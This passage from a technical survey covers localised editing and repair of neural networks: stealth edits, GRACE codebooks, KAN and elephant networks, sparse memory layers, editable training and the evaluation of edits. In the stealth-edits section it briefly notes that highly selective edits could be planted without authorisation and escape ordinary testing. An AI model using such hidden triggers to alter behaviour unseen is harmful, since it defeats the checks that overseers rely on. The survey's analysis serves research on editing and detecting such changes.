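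Fu and Li therefore built AlexNet's patches on the features of a late hidden layer, which reduced each patch to about 500,000 parameters. Fifty repairs lowered the network's accuracy from 83.1 to 81.3 percent, whereas decoupled repair had lowered it to 68.9 percent. However, the repair is now guaranteed to be local only in feature space, so any image whose features fall in the patched region receives the correction, however different its pixels are. This may help the repair generalise, but some of those images may not need the correction.

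It is also difficult to repair a whole property, such as a rule that slightly altering a picture must not change its label. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that in high dimensions, one property can cover many activation patterns. REASSURE would have to patch each faulty one.

### One selective unit in a language model

Editing methods for language models also apply the added component to hidden features. Most activate it only when the current features are close to those of the edited prompt, which is a simpler test than checking whether they lie in a particular linear region.

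Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, add a block with one hidden unit for each edit. The block takes the features at the prompt's last token, subtracts the average features of ordinary text and scales the result to length 1. Let φ be the result for the current prompt and τ the result for the edited one. The unit is active only if

> φ · τ > 1 − θ

With their setting of θ = 0.005, the ReLU outputs zero and the block adds nothing unless the two directions are within 5.7 degrees of each other. When the unit is active, its outgoing weights add a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The researchers find this vector by gradient descent.

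The chance that another prompt activates the unit depends on how widely the model's features are spread. Sutton and colleagues measure this by the *intrinsic dimension*. If x and y are the features of two randomly chosen prompts, it is

> n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y) · y ≥ δ )

With δ = 0, P is the probability that x reaches at least as far as y in y's direction. If x and y are random numbers between −1 and 1, x must have the same sign as y and be at least as far from zero. The probability of this is 1/4, so n = −1 + 2 = 1. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, n = d. For a language model's features, n is typically much lower than the number of features.

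Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt activates the unit with a probability of at most

> 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension at δ = 2θ(θ − 2), or about −0.02. The limit falls exponentially as n rises. It is about 1 in 1,450 if n is 20, and 1 in 1.5 million if n is 40.

The formula follows from comparing two independent random prompts. If both activate the unit, each is within 5.7 degrees of the edited prompt, so they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. The chance that both activate it therefore can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are that close, which is the P in the definition at this δ. Because the prompts are independent, the chance that both activate the unit is the square of the chance that one does, so the chance for one is at most the square root of P.

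In tests with 1,000 or 4,000 edits in one added block, other prompts very rarely activated the units. The exception was the early layers of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, where prompts for other edits activated the units more often. Intrinsic dimension was low in those layers, as the theorem would suggest. Edits worked best about halfway through the models, where intrinsic dimension was highest.

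The theorem applies to prompts drawn at random from the source used to measure n. Questions about closely related subjects may have features that cluster, which would make n lower and the guarantee weaker. The method is also designed to change the answer to a single prompt, not to its paraphrases. The same selectivity makes unauthorised edits hard to notice, because ordinary tests are unlikely to activate them.

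### Codebooks of stored edits

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, use a similar test but let its reach vary. Their editor, GRACE, attaches a *codebook* to one layer. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the list of features that entered the layer for the faulty input
- a value, which replaces the layer's output and which gradient descent adjusts until the model gives the right answer
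- a radius, which sets how close another input's features must be to the key.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before.

GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. Suppose each new entry starts with a radius of 1, and a new edit lies 1.5 from an existing key, so their areas would overlap. If both edits need the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to cover the new input. If they need different answers, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys.

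Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 successive corrections to T5, a small question-answering model. Its score on the edited questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning reached 0.82 on the edited questions and lowered the original score to 0.56. Because many corrections shared an answer, GRACE used only 137 keys. When they corrected 1,392 sentences in generated biographies, nearly every correction was different, so GRACE used 1,341 keys.

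Other editors store small weight changes instead of fixed outputs. MELO groups similar edits into clusters and activates a LoRA module for the nearest cluster. The cluster centres move as new edits arrive, and Luo and colleagues found that MELO retrieved the wrong module more often as these updates accumulated. In their own editor, the keys never change. Deleting a key undoes its edit exactly, which is hard to do after many overlapping changes to shared weights.

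### Missed paraphrases and false activations

A codebook leaves unrelated answers unchanged only if its entries stay inactive on unrelated prompts, and an edit generalises only if paraphrases activate its entry. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found that the features of an unrelated prompt are often closer to those of the edited prompt than a paraphrase's are. For example, "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be closer to the edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. Any radius around the edited prompt that includes the paraphrase then also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

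An irrelevant prompt with similar wording was closer than a paraphrase in 46 percent of cases for T5-small, 10 percent for GPT2-XL and 11 percent for Llama-2-7b. To reduce the problem, the researchers trained a small network to transform the features so that paraphrases move towards the edit and lookalikes move away. This lowered the three figures to 6.4, 2.8 and 0 percent. They then compared their editor, PENME, with GRACE and MELO on GPT2-XL, making 2,000 edits from CounterFact and 1,000 from ZsRE:

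| Editor | Facts | Paraphrases (%) | Other prompts unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | CounterFact | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| | ZsRE | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| MELO | CounterFact | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| | ZsRE | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| PENME | CounterFact | 87.5 | 84.7 |
| | ZsRE | 94.0 | 95.7 |

In most cases, GRACE and MELO either ignored nearly every paraphrase or changed nearly all the answers that should have stayed the same. Rizwan and colleagues attribute GRACE's scores to a very small radius. PENME was much better at balancing applying edits to paraphrases with preserving other answers, but on CounterFact it still changed about 15 percent of the answers it should have preserved.

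*HoReN* improves the trigger by comparing the direction of the features and ignoring their length. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, this raised success on paraphrases from 7 to 33 percent. Before looking for a match, the editor also moves each query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. A paraphrase usually resembles one key much more than the others, so it moves towards the right one, while an unrelated question hardly moves. This raised paraphrase success to 93 percent, with locality at 99 percent. The editor moves each query only once, because repeating the step until the query stopped moving would also draw unrelated questions to stored keys.

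These results depend on how closely the test questions resemble the edits. In ZsRE, the unrelated questions share neither subject nor wording with the edited ones. On WikiBigEdit, where they share subjects and relations with the edited ones, the editor's locality was only 63 to 68 percent, still above AlphaEdit's 17 to 27 percent.

A trigger that suits one set of facts may also fail on another. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) compares several *routers*, components that decide whether a stored edit applies. On CounterFact, the router that was best at matching questions to edits also activated edits for many neighbouring questions, and locality fell to 49 percent. On two other benchmarks, the same router made the most accurate decisions. On a harder test that included different questions about the same subject, routing by subject alone was right 79 percent of the time, and a trained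 router was right about 99 percent of the time. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) gives reason for caution about such comparisons, because its more elaborate routing produced statistically significant gains on current benchmarks, but further analysis showed that these gains were misleading.

Even when a trigger rarely misses, its misses can account for a large share of failures. Cai and colleagues tested 4,000 new paraphrases after making 2,000 edits to a memory that the model looks up by short word sequences. Only 1.95 percent of the paraphrases failed to activate an update for their own fact, but these made up half of all failures.

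A question that is correctly matched to an edit may still need a somewhat different answer. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) show in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* that when questions have several plausible answers, as in medical diagnosis, similar questions can call for very different probabilities. Their editor therefore stores a small change to the final layer's weights and applies it only to queries close to the edited one. The change acts on each query's own features, so the answer can still vary between queries. They also train the change on versions of the question that state which answer is correct, so that the model still responds to such details.

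Code is a harder test, because a new program may use an edited function in a context unlike the original example. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, changed how Python functions work and edited three models to use the new versions. On new problems, models edited with GRACE used the changed function correctly in only 13 to 19 percent of cases. In another 19 to 31 percent, they passed the tests by avoiding the function.

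The GRACE-edited models also solved only 83 to 93 percent of problems that involved no changed function, compared with 100 percent before editing. GRACE doesn't change the original weights, so one likely cause is that its added component activated on some of these problems. Some of the loss may be due to chance, since the researchers probably kept only problems the models had already solved, which would explain the perfect starting score. Methods that rewrite feed-forward weights did worse in most cases, and ROME scored between 36 and 75 percent.

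A codebook also keeps growing. The editor in *HoReN* adds about 4 million parameters for every 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits add about 200 million to a model of 8 billion. Storing extra paraphrases to improve generalisation makes the codebook grow faster. Rizwan and colleagues report that GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits. As entries crowd together, GRACE shrinks their radii, which can make it lose earlier edits even though the model's own weights never change.

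## Networks built so that each weight serves few inputs

Codebooks and patches confine an edit's effects by adding parts to a finished network. A designer can also build the network so that each weight affects the output at only a small share of inputs, or train an ordinary network so that edits disturb it less. These methods make edits more local, but they require more memory or reduce accuracy or generalisation.

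### One weight for each patch of input space

In the one-input example, the output at x = 1 should be 0 instead of −1. Suppose we store the curve as five heights, at x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, instead of using a network, and join them with straight lines. This is a simple *spline*, a curve made of short polynomial pieces. Raising the height at x = 1 by 1 corrects the output there. The output also rises by 0.5 at x = 0.75 and x = 1.25, but stays the same below 0.5 and above 1.5. When Sotoudeh and Thakur made the same correction by changing a network weight, the output at x = 2 rose by 2.

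Two other old methods work in a similar way. *Tile coding* divides the input range into tiles and gives each tile a weight. It normally uses several overlapping sets of tiles and adds the weights of all the tiles that contain the input. *Radial basis functions* are smooth bumps, each with a centre and a weight. A bell-shaped bump falls to about 1 percent of its peak three standard deviations from its centre, though it never quite reaches zero.

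The number of patches grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 10 patches along each input, a function of two inputs needs 100 weights and a function of six needs a million. A function that takes a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would need 10⁷⁸⁴. Almost all of these patches would contain no training examples, so their weights would keep their starting values and the network's output there would be arbitrary. Placing bumps only around the training examples saves memory, but the network then gives no useful output for an image that falls between the bumps.

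### Splines on the connections

A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) avoids this explosion by using only splines of one variable. Each connection applies its own adjustable curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and each unit adds up the results. With 10 heights per curve, a unit that receives 784 pixels needs only 7,840 heights.

The saving makes each patch much larger. Suppose that y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂), and an edit raises φ₁ around x₁ = 1 to correct the output at (1, 1). Because φ₁ doesn't depend on x₂, the edit raises the output by the same amount at (1, 100) and at every other point where x₁ = 1. Two photographs with hundreds of pixels nearly always have similar values at some of the same pixels, so an edit for one photograph nearly always changes parts of some curves that the other also uses. In later layers, the splines act on sums, which can be equal for very different inputs. Each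 curve also includes a base function that is not confined to a patch.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced KANs, found them robust against forgetting on synthetic regression problems. Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested whether this holds for harder problems. They first trained a small KAN on binary addition in five rounds, adding 1 to the digits 1 to 9 in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on up to 5. After all five rounds, forgetting was below one millionth. But this network receives only two bits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs, and the first task covers six of them. The errors on later tasks also fell during the first one, which left later training with little to change. The result is therefore weak evidence about locality.

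With decimal numbers, the network did forget. After all five tasks, its mean squared error on the first had risen by 0.68 with splines of 10 intervals and by 0.57 with splines of 20. Each weight in a finer spline affects a smaller part of the curve, and forgetting was roughly proportional to the overlap between the parts of the curves that different tasks used.

On images, the result depended on the dataset. Rahman and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of small transformers with KAN layers and trained them on two image classes at a time. They compared these with ordinary transformers trained with *elastic weight consolidation*, a penalty on changing weights that matter for earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the KAN version still classified the first two classes perfectly after learning the next two, but only with up to eight images per task. The ordinary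 version's accuracy on the first two classes fell to about 80 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied, the ordinary version did better.

They also built LoRA modules from KAN layers and used them to edit facts in Llama 2, in five batches of two to five facts. With the larger of two module sizes, the edited models got 39 to 60 percent of the earlier facts right after the last batch, compared with 27 to 51 percent for ordinary LoRA. With the smaller size, the KAN modules did better than ordinary LoRA in only 9 of 16 settings, although they had about nine times as many trainable parameters. With both kinds of module, the models lost about half of the earlier facts after at most 25 edits.

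Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor results on complex data to its higher dimension. The experiments fit this explanation, but their theorem does not support it well. The theorem bounds forgetting by a patch radius r raised to a power that grows with the dimension, so if r is below 1, the bound shrinks as the dimension rises.

### The elephant function

Another approach keeps ordinary connections but changes the activation function. If an edit also changes the hidden weights, sparse features alone do not confine its effects, because a unit whose feature is zero at some input can still have a steep slope there.

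Lan and Mahmood (2023), in *Elephant Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a bell-shaped function whose value and slope both vanish away from its centre. They named it after its outline and the saying that an elephant never forgets. In the general form that Lan and colleagues use in their later paper, it is

> σ(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|ᵈ)

where z is the unit's weighted sum, h is the height of the bell, a sets its width and d sets how steeply its sides fall. With h = a = 1 and d = 8, it compares with tanh as follows:

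| z | Value, tanh | Slope, tanh | Value, elephant | Size of slope, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

A tanh unit has almost no slope when its weighted input sum is far from zero. Its value stays close to 1 or −1, though, so an edit to the output weights still changes the network's output at those inputs. A ReLU unit's value and slope are both zero, but only when the sum is negative.

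As d grows, the bell approaches a rectangle that is 2a wide. For a network with one hidden layer and this limiting function, with h = 1, Lan and Mahmood prove that the tangent kernel K(x, x\*) is exactly zero if

> |vⱼ · (x − x\*)| > 2a for every hidden unit j

where vⱼ is the list of the unit's incoming weights. The left side is the difference between the unit's sums at the two inputs. If the sums are more than 2a apart, they can't both fall inside the rectangle, so no unit is active at both inputs.

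This condition is hard to meet in a wide network, because some units will probably have incoming weights almost at right angles to x − x\*, so their sums barely differ between the two inputs. Each elephant unit responds to inputs in an unbounded band between two parallel hyperplanes. Many bands contain the target, but only a few of those are likely to contain any particular distant input too. An edit can therefore have little effect on distant inputs even where the theorem does not apply.

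The rectangle itself has zero slope everywhere except at its edges, so gradient descent could not train the hidden weights with it. The experiments set d to 4 or 8.

### What elephant networks gain and lose

In the sine-curve test, the ReLU network ended with a mean squared error of 0.47, while the elephant network reached 0.008. A network trained to have sparse features, but with ordinary activation functions, still had an error of 0.41, which supports the argument that sparse features are not enough.

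Lan and Mahmood also trained networks on image classes two at a time, using each image in only one pass through the data. Some of the networks received raw pixels, and others received features from a network that had already learned from a large set of photographs. These are the results for networks without convolutional layers:

| Images | Units in last hidden layer | Accuracy, ReLU (%) | Accuracy, elephant (%) |
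|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| | 10,000 | 62.1 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10, raw pixels | 1,000 | 15.1 | 19.7 |
| | 10,000 | 17.3 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 1,000 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| | 10,000 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, pretrained features | 10,000 | 24.9 | 24.1 |
| | 100,000 | 26.4 | 35.0 |

The elephant function helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but on Tiny ImageNet it needed 100,000 units to do so. On CIFAR-10, pretrained features made a much bigger difference than the activation function. On the digits, a design inspired by the fruit fly's brain reached 91 percent with 10,000 units, but it requires a signal when one pair of classes ends and the next begins.

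Only the last hidden layer of these networks used the elephant function. In early trials, using it in every layer lowered accuracy, probably because the network became less able to learn new things. The earlier layers therefore kept ordinary activation functions, which don't limit how many inputs are affected by a change to those layers' weights.

Forgetting is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from its own experience and new updates can undo earlier ones. The usual remedy is a *replay buffer*, which stores past experiences so that the program can train on them repeatedly. Lan and Mahmood tested a standard method called DQN on four simple control tasks and games. In three of the four, the elephant network with a buffer of only 32 experiences did about as well as an ordinary network with a buffer of 10,000.

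Lan and colleagues later tested the elephant function on ten Atari games, using a buffer of one million experiences. With DQN, it had a higher average score than ReLU in eight games. With Rainbow, a more advanced method, it was ahead in only five. It also showed no clear advantage on simulated robots with SAC, a different type of method. The best width a varied from about 0.1 in one Atari game to about 1.2 in another, and the researchers have no principled way to choose it.

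### Memory layers that read only a few slots

A *memory layer* replaces a feed-forward block in a transformer. It has many *slots*, each with a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query and finds the k keys whose inner products with the query are largest. It turns these inner products into positive weights sᵢ that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding values.

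Suppose k is 2 and the inner products with four keys are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1. The layer reads the first two slots, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Changing the third or fourth value does not affect the output for this token.

If a gradient step at the target x\* changes only the values, each slot's value moves in proportion to its weight sᵢ(x\*). The relative change in the lookup's result at another input x is then

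> Σ sᵢ(x) sᵢ(x\*) / Σ sᵢ(x\*)²

This is the formula for the smallest output-layer edit, with the lookup weights as features. At most k of these weights are nonzero for any input, and if two inputs share no slot, an edit at one doesn't change the output at the other at all. Sparsity is enough to ensure this because the keys and the rest of the network stay fixed, so the edit can't change the features.

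In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with one such layer. The layer had a million slots and made four lookups of 32 slots each for every token. Its values alone contain about a billion numbers, compared with 50 million in the feed-forward block it replaced.

### Choosing which slots to train

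Fine-tuning every slot that the new data uses still causes forgetting. A single training batch can use between a thousand and a million slots, and some of them help with general tasks such as predicting sentence structure. Changing those slots affects the output for many unrelated texts.

Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that are specific to the new data. They rank slots by TF-IDF, a score from document search that is high for words that are common in one document and rare in others. For slot i, the score is

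> (slot i's share of the batch's reads) × log( (B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1) )

B is the number of background batches, here 1,000 drawn from general pretraining text, and Bᵢ is the number of those that read slot i. A slot that receives 2 percent of the reads but appears in every background batch scores 0.02 × log(1), which is zero. A slot that receives only 0.5 percent of the reads but appears in nine background batches scores 0.005 × log(100.1), or 0.023. At each step, the method trains the values of the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

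They tested this by teaching the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one after another, with 500 trainable slots per step. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, using F1, a score for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. F1 fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning and 71 percent after LoRA, but only 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

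Part of this gap comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but the gap was smaller. Full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, but they also learned fewer of the new facts.

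Ranking slots for training only by how often the batch read them led to similar learning but more forgetting, especially when few slots were trainable. Using TriviaQA itself as the background text also increased forgetting, because the ranking no longer avoided slots used for other kinds of text. The protection therefore depends on the sample of background text, as AlphaEdit's depends on its sample of facts.

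The method can generalise because the model reads some of the same slots for different wordings of a fact. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the training paraphrases of its answer typically had 100 to 500 slots in common. A question about the name of a cat in a television series shared 169 slots with its paraphrases, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. They tested only factual learning, and they write that skills such as reasoning and coding remain to be tried.

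### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues included the memory layer in their model from the start of pretraining, which someone editing an existing model cannot do. In 2026, four researchers together published two papers on adding memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open language model.

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared two designs, one that replaced three feed-forward blocks with memory layers and one that added memory layers alongside them. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 general chat responses, then fine-tuned the values on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions. They ranked slots either by TF-IDF or by a rule, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that compares each slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in background text.

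| Method | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Memory as replacement, KL | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory as replacement, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

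Added memory with the KL rule did almost no damage, but it gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as LoRA. With TF-IDF, the model hardly learned anything, so its low forgetting means little. A fair comparison would measure the damage from LoRA at the same 2.5-point gain, which Gupta and colleagues did not do. They also note that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of the initial training on chat responses.

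The added layers made the model about 10.5 percent larger. Replacing the feed-forward blocks added only 2.6 percent, but it threw away what those blocks had learned, and later training did not make up for that.

The other paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), used only replacement. The model's performance dropped as soon as the researchers swapped the layers, so they had to train the new ones on general instructions before teaching the model any facts. The sparse method then learned TriviaQA facts quickly and forgot less than full fine-tuning. The KL rule led to slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF on TriviaQA but was more stable on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. This evidence is weaker than the first paper's because Goyal and colleagues give the results only as curves, do not compare the method with LoRA, and describe the target task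 and the amount of recovery data inconsistently across sections.

### Training a network to accept edits

Editable training does not depend on a particular architecture. It trains the weights of an ordinary network so that later edits succeed quickly and cause few side effects. At each training step, Sinitsin and colleagues do the following:

1. Pick an image and a random label for it.
2. Edit the network with up to ten gradient steps, until it gives that label.
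3. Compare the outputs of the edited and unedited networks on other images.
4. Adjust the original weights to reduce the combined loss

> task loss + c₁ · (amount by which the edit fell short) + c₂ · (KL divergence between the two networks' outputs)

The last step computes gradients through the edit itself to find changes to the original weights that would have made the edit less disruptive. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much edit success and locality count in training relative to ordinary accuracy.

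They tested the method on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, making 1,000 separate edits that each trained the network to assign a random label to one test image. Some of the edits used RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

| Training | Edit | Error before edits (%) | Drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | plain gradient descent, all layers | 6.3 | 3.8 |
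| Ordinary | RMSProp, third of four groups of layers | 6.3 | 1.77 |
| Editable, c₂ = 0.01 | same | 6.31 | 0.86 |
| Editable, c₂ = 0.1 | same | 7.19 | 0.65 |

Choosing a better edit method and better layers halved the drawdown without any special training. Editable training halved it again with almost no loss of accuracy, but a stronger locality penalty made the network less accurate even before any edit. The choice of layers mattered a great deal in the ordinary network, where editing only the first group lowered accuracy by 18 to 23 points. Early edits did the most damage, as they did in SqueezeNet, another image classifier.

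In the ordinary network, edits harmed classification most for images from the edited image's original class. Sinitsin and colleagues suggest that editable training produces features that let an edit affect those images less.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they fine-tuned networks that were already trained. When they edited one of ResNet-18's existing groups of layers, fine-tuning reduced drawdown only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. With an extra layer near the output, drawdown was 0.57 points, compared with 2.80 when they trained the same layer only to reproduce the original network's predictions. At this scale, most of the benefit depended on also adding a layer.

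Training the network on realistic edits also reduces drawdown. When Sinitsin and colleagues corrected a network's labels for photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong, drawdown was 0.31 points after training on random labels and 0.15 after training on labels about as plausible to the network as real corrections. After these edits, the network gave the new label to the most similar photograph in the test set about 86 percent of the time, which is good generalisation if both photographs show the same kind of object.

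The method also worked for a German–English translation model, where it more than halved the average loss of translation quality per edit without lowering the model's quality before editing. Its main drawback is longer training, which took about 2.5 times as long on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the ImageNet networks took less than 48 hours on one graphics card. Editable training only lowers the average disturbance over the edits and images used in training, so unlike a patch or an unread memory slot, it guarantees nothing about any particular input.

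## Checking what an edit changed

No method for editing shared weights guarantees that a language model's other answers stay the same, so a tester has to check the edited network before it is used. The tester needs a copy of the unedited network and a set of test inputs chosen before the edit. Testing starts with the target input and its paraphrases, then covers closely related inputs, unrelated inputs and general ability. Each test can miss damage, but in small networks a proof can sometimes cover what the tests miss.

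### The target

For a language model, the success rate depends heavily on how the tester scores the output. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual scoring with more realistic conditions. In the usual scoring, the prompt is just the question used for the edit. The tester uses *teacher forcing*, supplying the correct previous tokens at each step even if the model would have produced different ones. The tester also stops the output when it is as long as the right answer, and gives partial credit for a partly correct answer.

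The researchers changed these settings for single edits to Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
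| Output runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

The last change lowered the scores of the first three editors by more than 17 points each, because many outputs began with the right answer and then added something false or repetitive. One edited model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A tester should therefore use prompts like those that users will write and let the model finish its answer.

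An edited model that writes the new answer may still fail to choose it when the prompt changes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then offered the old and new answers as multiple-choice options. After editing with RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 72.5 percent of the facts but chose it for only 41.9 percent, compared with 33.7 percent before editing. After editing with AlphaEdit, it chose the new answer for 79.4 percent. But when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, that figure fell to 5.9 percent, below the unedited model's 14.0 percent. Gu and colleagues conclude that the old fact often survives the edit. Another possible explanation is that edits carry over poorly to a new question format.

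Edited code models can pass tests by avoiding the changed function, so Chhetri and colleagues also wrote problems that could be solved only by using it. Given five attempts at each problem, no edited model solved more than 20 percent. The scores are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests there were very few problems.

### Paraphrases and negations

Paraphrase tests usually check only that the new answer appears. A model that gives this answer whenever the subject's name appears would pass all of them, so the tester also needs questions for which the new answer is wrong.

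In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made such questions by adding "not" to the edited prompts. For example, one edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test prompt was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of nine editors. The edited models still gave the new answer to 67 to 77 percent of the negated prompts on CounterFact and 83 to 89 percent on ZsRE, but only 4 to 8 percent on another dataset. Part of the problem may predate the edits, since Chang and colleagues found that a statement and its negation have similar gradients in ordinary language models.

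True-or-false questions revealed a similar weakness. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer for 93.4 percent of CounterFact facts. But when Liu and colleagues (2025) asked it whether the statement containing that answer was true, it answered "true" only 37.3 percent of the time.

### Near neighbours

There are several ways to choose the neighbours. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) tests models that store a network of facts and rank possible answers to a query. It compares three sets of protected facts:

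- facts whose scores depend directly on an edited parameter
- other correct answers to the edited query
- correct answers to other queries about the same relation.

An edit causes damage if it pushes a protected answer out of the top k places. The paper also reports the share of edits that both succeed and cause no damage, which cannot be calculated from the two separate averages. If 90 percent of edits succeed and 90 percent cause no damage, the share that does both could be anywhere from 80 to 90 percent.

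Because CounterFact's neighbour test compares only the old and new answers, it can miss a switch to a third one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much this matters. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at once, varying the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving its behaviour on ordinary text:

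| Weight on ordinary text | Standard neighbour score (%) | Same most probable token as before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| unedited model | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

The standard score fell by only 2.6 points from the strongest protection to the weakest, while agreement with the unedited model fell by 21.3 points. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits a model's moral judgements, had a similar problem. The standard locality score was identical in every comparison, despite real differences between the editors.

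Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend directly comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the overlap between the k most probable tokens. If three of the top five tokens are the same, the overlap is 60 percent. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses both measures alongside the standard score. Both measures cover only the first token of the answer, so they can miss later errors. They also count a harmless change of wording as a change.

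### Unrelated inputs

Tests on unrelated questions often compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer. In the ZsRE dataset, only about a third of the unedited Llama model's answers agreed with the reference, so the score is a poor measure of what the edit changed. After edits with a method called AdaEdit, this score rose from 38.6 to 48.0 percent, even though the model's most probable token stayed the same for only 13.8 percent of the unrelated questions.

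Locality can also be misleading for a single edit, as two edits to GPT-2-XL by Yang and colleagues (2024) show:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | Accuracy on PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 68.39 | 70.8 |
| maker of the software Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 54.6 |
| headquarters of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 70.8 |

PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and guessing gets half of its questions right. The first edit scored perfect locality but ruined the model. The second changed an answer it should have preserved and scored zero, but it left the model's general ability almost intact. Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that locality tests sample too few questions and that completing a short factual prompt uses only a small part of what a language model can do. Two measures of text quality were no better at identifying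 the broken model. One measures repeated phrases and gave the two models similar scores. The other compares their text with a reference and gave the broken model a better score.

A larger and more varied sample makes such accidents less likely. The tester should look at the worst individual edits as well as the average.

### General ability

Measuring perplexity is a first check that takes little compute. Yang and colleagues (2024) produced 23 edited versions of each of three language models, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Performance on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose, so a very high value is a reliable sign of collapse.

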